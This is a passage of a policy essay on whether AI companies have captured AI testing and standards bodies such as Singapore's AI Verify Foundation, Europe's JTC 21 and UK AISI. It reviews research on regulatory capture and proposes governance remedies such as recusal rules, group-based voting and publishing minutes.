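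JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of participants, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and found 143 of them. According to its report *Bias baked in* (2025), 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. The full committee has more than 200 experts, so the true shares may differ, but the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepts that industry has the majority. The Commission said data protection and copyright prevented wider sharing of the participant list and the minutes. By comparison, it is easy to look up that Google has a vote in the AI Verify Foundation.

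A list of organisations doesn't show who does the work, though. An officer on one national AI standards committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Participation is also lopsided at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for websites and browsers. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) uses a Gini index to measure how unevenly representatives in the consortium's groups are spread across its members. The index is 0 if every member sends the same number and approaches 1 if one member sends nearly everyone. It was 0.68 in groups with a formal charter and 0.44 in groups without one. Apart from independent invited experts, the four largest contingents came from major browser makers.

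The AI Verify Foundation also has many members, but a handful of companies could still supply most of the outside work. A yearly count of contributions, grouped by the contributor's employer, would show whether they do.

Published rules are another advantage of membership. Outsiders can work out from the Foundation's charter how many votes it takes to amend it, which they can't do with an unpublished memorandum. They can also compare the charter with those of similar bodies. The PyTorch Foundation (2025), which supports a widely used programming library for AI, keeps its board meetings private too, so the practice isn't unique to Singapore.

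In other respects the PyTorch Foundation's charter is stricter. It gives general members one board seat for every ten members, up to three seats, and keeps the board out of the technical management of the software. It also treats a company and its subsidiaries as a single member. Under that rule, IBM and Red Hat would share one vote in the AI Verify Foundation instead of having one each.

The AI Verify Foundation arguably needs stricter rules than PyTorch. Companies that build products with PyTorch suffer if the library gets worse, but a company that sells a chatbot may benefit if the official test misses the chatbot's faults.

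### When rivals check one another

Membership also brings competitors together. If Microsoft proposed a benchmark that favored its own models, Google and AWS would have strong reason to object, and they know enough to notice a bias that an official negotiating with Microsoft alone might miss.

This safeguard fails when the competitors want the same thing. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, faced competition from plastic. A professional panel of the association responsible for the electrical code had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, which then needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting. According to the US Supreme Court, steel producers and their sales agents agreed to pack the meeting with new members solely to vote against the proposal. They brought in 230 people, according to Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit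 Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, and the proposal failed. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Court ruled against Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer.

The steel companies' case comes closer than most to Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because it involved a particular decision, a plan to change it and a group of members who carried out the plan. The AI Verify Foundation would be harder to pack, because only premier members vote and the Foundation seems to control admissions. But the steel companies had a wealthy rival that knew it had lost and could sue, while a patient who gets bad advice from a poorly tested chatbot is unlikely to know that a committee ever discussed the test.

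A more recent dispute suggests that a wider mix of participants can limit industry influence. A Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and the corresponding work in JTC 21. According to an expert who took part in both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international standard unchanged.

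JTC 21 wouldn't do so. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described the international committee as almost exclusively Big Tech and JTC 21 as more diverse. One problem was the definition of risk. The AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the international standard covers risks to the organisation. The expert said the international definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, and that nobody challenged it until the European committee took it up. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted European law and changing what didn't.

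Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and some of its sources were anonymous. The European Commission independently confirmed the mismatch over risk, but not the account of who had pushed for the standard. The AI Act probably helped too, since it gave critics a definition to point to. The dispute also delayed work on that part of the European standards by more than a year.

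Singapore's proposed standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is going through the same international system. Methods that IMDA developed with a fairly broad group of companies could therefore pass through a much narrower group before they reach other countries.

An industry turned down by an open standards body can sometimes take its proposal to another one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, refused a request from BITS, a banking group, for a weaker variant of the encryption standard TLS 1.3. BITS then took its proposal to the European standards body ETSI, which published a version in October 2018, according to the digital rights group EFF. Google and Microsoft would find another forum more easily in Singapore, because each already has a separate memorandum with the government.

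### What companies get for joining

A company with a product to sell can vote on what the Foundation's tools should cover. The best defence of this arrangement is that IMDA needs the companies' expertise and can overrule them. But hospitals and banks, which have no votes, also know a great deal about how AI fails.

Joining also brings publicity. Alteryx, a software company, describes itself as "a leader in responsible AI" on an AI Verify Foundation page. The Foundation presents this as the company's own statement, but some readers will take it as approval because it appears on a government subsidiary's website. The charter doesn't require companies to test any products before joining. Members may reply that publicity is a fair exchange for their engineers' time, and that critics can hold them to a public commitment. The Foundation could reduce the confusion by stating next to the testimonials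 that membership doesn't mean it has tested or endorsed anything.

Civil society has no reserved seats either. The chair can appoint non-voting outsiders, but European experience suggests this may not achieve much. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting, also without votes. The representative of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that keeping up with the meetings and gathering comments was a full-time job. Another non-profit participant needed nine months to get access to the documents.

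According to the same investigation, the few civil-society experts on JTC 21 did think they were making a difference in the working groups. They could speak while the text could still be changed. An outsider on the Foundation's committee would have much less influence if they saw a proposal only after IMDA and the companies had agreed on it.

### One company at a time

The main argument for bilateral agreements is access. UK AISI and CAISI have tested unreleased models, which a company would be unlikely to share with a committee that includes its competitors. Companies also have no vote on what UK AISI tests or publishes.

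The companies that work with UK AISI, however, have something stronger than a vote, because they control access to their unreleased models. Google alone decides whether UK AISI sees a new Gemini model before launch, and if Anthropic stopped working with UK AISI, no other company could supply an unreleased Claude model. At the Foundation, the other premier members can outvote Google, and other members could write the code that IBM would have written if it left.

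Membership wouldn't solve this problem, because a company can remain a member without giving testers access to its models, as Google seems to do in Singapore. A government that wants access therefore needs either a law or something to offer that the company values. Testers can give early warning of a dangerous fault, and many customers find a company's claims more convincing when a public laboratory has checked them. UK AISI eventually got access to Mythos 5.1 despite its harsh report on Mythos 5, which suggests Anthropic still saw some value in the relationship.

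Governments cannot entirely avoid depending on a few firms, because only a few build frontier models. They can reduce this dependence by also testing open-weight models, but the companies that share the most may then get the worst publicity, as DeepSeek did from CAISI.

The secrecy is harder to justify. Details of how a company protects an unreleased model have to stay private, but METR's disclosure of Anthropic's veto and Australia's published memorandum suggest that most other terms can be made public.

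### What researchers have found

Researchers have grown more alarmed about industry influence over AI policy since 2024, but their work still contains little proof of capture. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In each interview, they showed a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

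Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and management of the information that reaches officials in nine. Most interviewees didn't think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and worried less about the classic form of capture, in which established companies want strict rules that keep competitors out.

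Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms probably made them more likely to mention them, and a company lobbyist might have given different answers. The interviews also predate CAISI, the White House accord and most of the agreements compared here. But the emphasis on agenda-setting is relevant to the AI Verify Foundation, where a company's most valuable power is its say over which test comes next.

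Wei and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about what AI regulation should achieve. The experts named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. That disagreement makes capture harder to prove. For example, a test cheap enough for a small business might support innovation but still miss serious faults.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), published two years later, is much sharper in tone. It lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common types were influencing public debate and knowledge, and evading laws on matters such as privacy and copyright or interpreting them in disputed ways. It calls on policymakers and the public to treat the problem as an emergency.

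Birhane and colleagues explain, however, that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the 249 instances can't be read as 249 captured decisions. News articles also tend to cover conflict and misconduct, so a quiet meeting about a benchmark would rarely appear in the sample. The study gives a good idea of the methods available to companies, but it can't show whether anyone used them on a testing body.

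In the newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments that companies and others sent to officials on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, and compared businesses with other groups.

For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited more research and legal sources. If companies were capturing regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, their comments should contain more of it. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of informational capture.

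"Alone" matters here because a company that can call the commerce secretary doesn't need a long list of references in its comment, and the study can't detect phone calls. The study also leaves out requests that never led to a government response, so it could have missed companies that succeeded in preventing a rule. Still, the result is evidence against the simple explanation that companies win by knowing more and writing more.

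Tran and colleagues could do the research because US agencies put most comments online, and the researchers filed a freedom of information request for others. Outsiders couldn't do similar research on the Starter Kit consultation unless IMDA released the responses.

### Voluntary tests and binding rules

Singapore defends its voluntary approach on practical grounds. MDDI told Parliament that testing standards are still developing, and a binding rule based on a poor test could force companies to spend money without making anyone safer. Guidance is easier to revise than law. EDB reported that the draft Starter Kit drew on practitioners' experience in the 2025 pilot to keep the advice practical, and companies have more reason to share that experience frankly when programmes are voluntary.

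Yew and Judge, cited by Tran and colleagues, argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Ed Newton-Rex's objection to relying on volunteers in Britain applies at least as well to Singapore. Even Josephine Teo expects AI to need something like aviation's safety regime eventually.

Binding rules wouldn't remove industry influence. In Europe, companies moved from lobbying over the AI Act to writing the standards that support it, and they have more reason to shape a test once the law relies on it. A defender of Singapore's approach could fairly argue that a captured voluntary test does less damage, because companies and regulators can ignore it.

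Europe relies on a public authority to check the finished standards. European Commission staff will review them before they gain legal effect, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers of JTC 21. But the department responsible had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, so its reviewers may have to judge the standards without a complete record of who those experts work for.

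The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration and describes the Commission's review of the standards as meaningful. It also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. In principle, IMDA has a similar safeguard, since it can refuse to publish a test that the Foundation's companies have weakened. But IMDA lacks a statute that defines the harm the test is supposed to prevent, like the one that helped JTC 21 reject the international definition of risk.

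### Looking for a decision that members changed

Anyone alleging capture needs to identify a decision, such as dropping a risk, weakening a threshold or suppressing a result. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of AI Verify Foundation members bringing about such a decision.

The category of extreme risks comes closest to being a dropped risk, since it appears in the Foundation's 2023 catalogue but not in IMDA's Starter Kit. The two documents are for different readers, which could innocently explain the omission, and no public evidence shows that a member asked for it.

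Members had little opportunity to weaken thresholds, because each company already sets most of its own. They also had little need to suppress results, because the Sandbox's rules keep scores private unless participants agree to share them. Companies presumably like both features, and IMDA has respectable reasons for them. As a result, the programme involves few decisions in which anyone could catch a member interfering.

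There is no proven case of capture at the other bodies either. CAISI's halt in publishing comes closest to a suppressed result, but no public evidence links it to a company. UK AISI has publicly criticised its partners, although it may have other findings that it never released. Outsiders can trace so little of the NIST consortium's output to its members that there is hardly anything to examine.

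How reassuring this is depends on whether the public record would reveal capture. Readers can see from the Foundation's code and IMDA's drafts that a test or a risk has been removed, but not which company asked for the change. If a member persuaded IMDA not to create a test before anyone had written it, there would probably be no public trace.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that companies have captured the Foundation's roadmap, and that capture would leave public evidence only 10% of the time. If no evidence turns up, the chance should fall only to about 28%. If the Foundation published its minutes and votes, capture might leave evidence 70% of the time, and finding none would lower the chance to about 11%. If companies have not captured the Foundation, it therefore has a good deal to gain from openness, because at present it has almost no way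 to show that.

### Recusal, votes and publication

The Global Network Initiative is a working example of several remedies. It brings together technology companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), investors and academics to protect free expression and privacy. Its *Governance Charter* (2024) sets out a board of up to six company representatives, three from NGOs, two academics, one investor and an independent chair. Companies are the largest group but can't win a vote alone.

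A conflict-of-interest policy can require the initiative's board members to sit out a decision. The initiative also accredits the independent assessors who check its member companies. Any participant can raise a new concern about an assessor's independence from a particular company, and the board or a committee must then rule on it. The AI Verify Foundation could adopt both rules for its accreditation programme. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) notes that the programme is said to be the first in Asia. Accreditation could therefore be valuable to Resaro, and its competitors need to know that Resaro's vote didn't help it get accredited.

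Recusal would work less well for the roadmap. Nearly every premier member sells AI products or services that a new test of language-model applications could affect. If all of them recused themselves, the committee would lose its quorum and IMDA would be more or less alone. It would be better to let companies vote on the roadmap but require them to declare which of their products the test covers.

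Adding enough civil-society votes to put the companies in a minority might make the Foundation's committee too large to accomplish much. Seven new non-company seats would produce an eight-all tie, assuming that IMDA voted with the newcomers, and an eighth would put the companies in a minority on a committee of 17. The Global Network Initiative avoids this problem by requiring support from at least half of each group, as well as two-thirds of the whole board, for its most important decisions. Two of its three NGO representatives can therefore block a change to the charter, however the companies vote.

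With a similar rule, three seats at the Foundation might be enough. A hospital, a consumer association and a university could hold them, and the committee couldn't drop a test from the roadmap if two of the three objected. The rule should probably not apply to adding a test, because a veto could then delay useful work. IMDA would also have to pay for the representatives' time. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise for civil society. Without these, the representatives would depend on the companies to explain what they were voting on.

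Experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* suggest a more ambitious change. They want the EU to keep its private standards bodies but add a more open alternative, in which the Commission would issue its own specifications after a public process. IMDA already has something similar, because it publishes the Starter Kits under its own name. It could make that process more open by inviting public comments on every kit, including the next version of the one on agents.

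Publishing minutes would cost less than any of this. The Global Network Initiative publishes summaries of its board meetings without attributing remarks to anyone. This protects frank discussion, but it wouldn't help much with an accusation of capture, which depends on who asked for what. The AI Verify Foundation would do better to name who proposed and voted for what. Companies might do more of their persuading before the meeting, as they probably do already, but they would still have to defend their votes.

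A duty to publish would help the testing bodies most, provided it allowed exceptions for security. UK AISI and CAISI could list every model they test and every refusal, state whether the developer could block a report, and explain any long delay in publishing findings. The duty would be hardest to remove quietly if it were set out in statute.

The Sandbox needs a gentler version, because volunteers might leave if every bad score became public. IMDA could collect participants' results in confidence and publish totals, such as how many of the 13 latest applications missed their own thresholds at first and how many met them after fixes. It could also publish the responses to its Starter Kit consultation, with trade secrets removed. Researchers could then check whether the companies that sell AI asked for easier tests and whether they got them.
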